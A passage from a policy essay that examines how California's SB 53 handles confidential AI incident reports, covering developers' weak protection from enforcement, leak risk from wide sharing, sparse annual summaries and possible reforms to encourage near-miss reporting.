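The compromise does not protect a developer from the authority that receives its report. Nothing in SB 53's reporting section bars the state from using a report against the company that filed it. California's attorney general can seek fines under the law and may pass incident reports to other agencies. In this respect, a developer has less protection than a Danish pilot or an American pilot who reports to NASA. Developers might be willing to report a catastrophe on these terms because they could hardly hide it, but they would have little reason to volunteer a near miss.

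The secrecy is also harder to keep as more legislators, agencies and federal offices receive the reports, because any of them could leak one. Arnold and Llerena want reports shared more widely with officials who can act on them, and complain that some state laws restrict this sharing. Their argument is sound, because a warning that stays in an emergency office may help nobody. But a developer would reasonably expect a report sent to several agencies to become public more often than one kept by a single investigator.

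The yearly summary may contain too little detail for other developers to learn much from it. If the state receives three reports, it could publish the total and say that two involved internal use of models. Anything more might identify a developer, especially one that has already made a public statement about an incident. From 2028, readers can also compare California's summary with New York's, and a detail that one state leaves out may appear in the other's. With dozens of reports, the states could safely describe common causes, but the narrow definition makes that many reports unlikely.

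Lawmakers could require a developer to publish its name when its model harms an outsider, since the victim knows anyway, and let it report internal near misses to a body without enforcement powers. That would reserve anonymity for the cases where it is most likely to affect the decision to report. Lawmakers would need to define the boundary carefully, because a developer might describe a break-in as a near miss if the victim had not noticed any damage.

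California could also measure whether its confidential channel reveals anything new. The Office of Emergency Services knows which company sent each report, so its summary could state how many of the incidents were already public. The public would not otherwise have heard of the rest by then. Publishing that number would not identify anyone unless it was very small and readers already suspected a particular developer.
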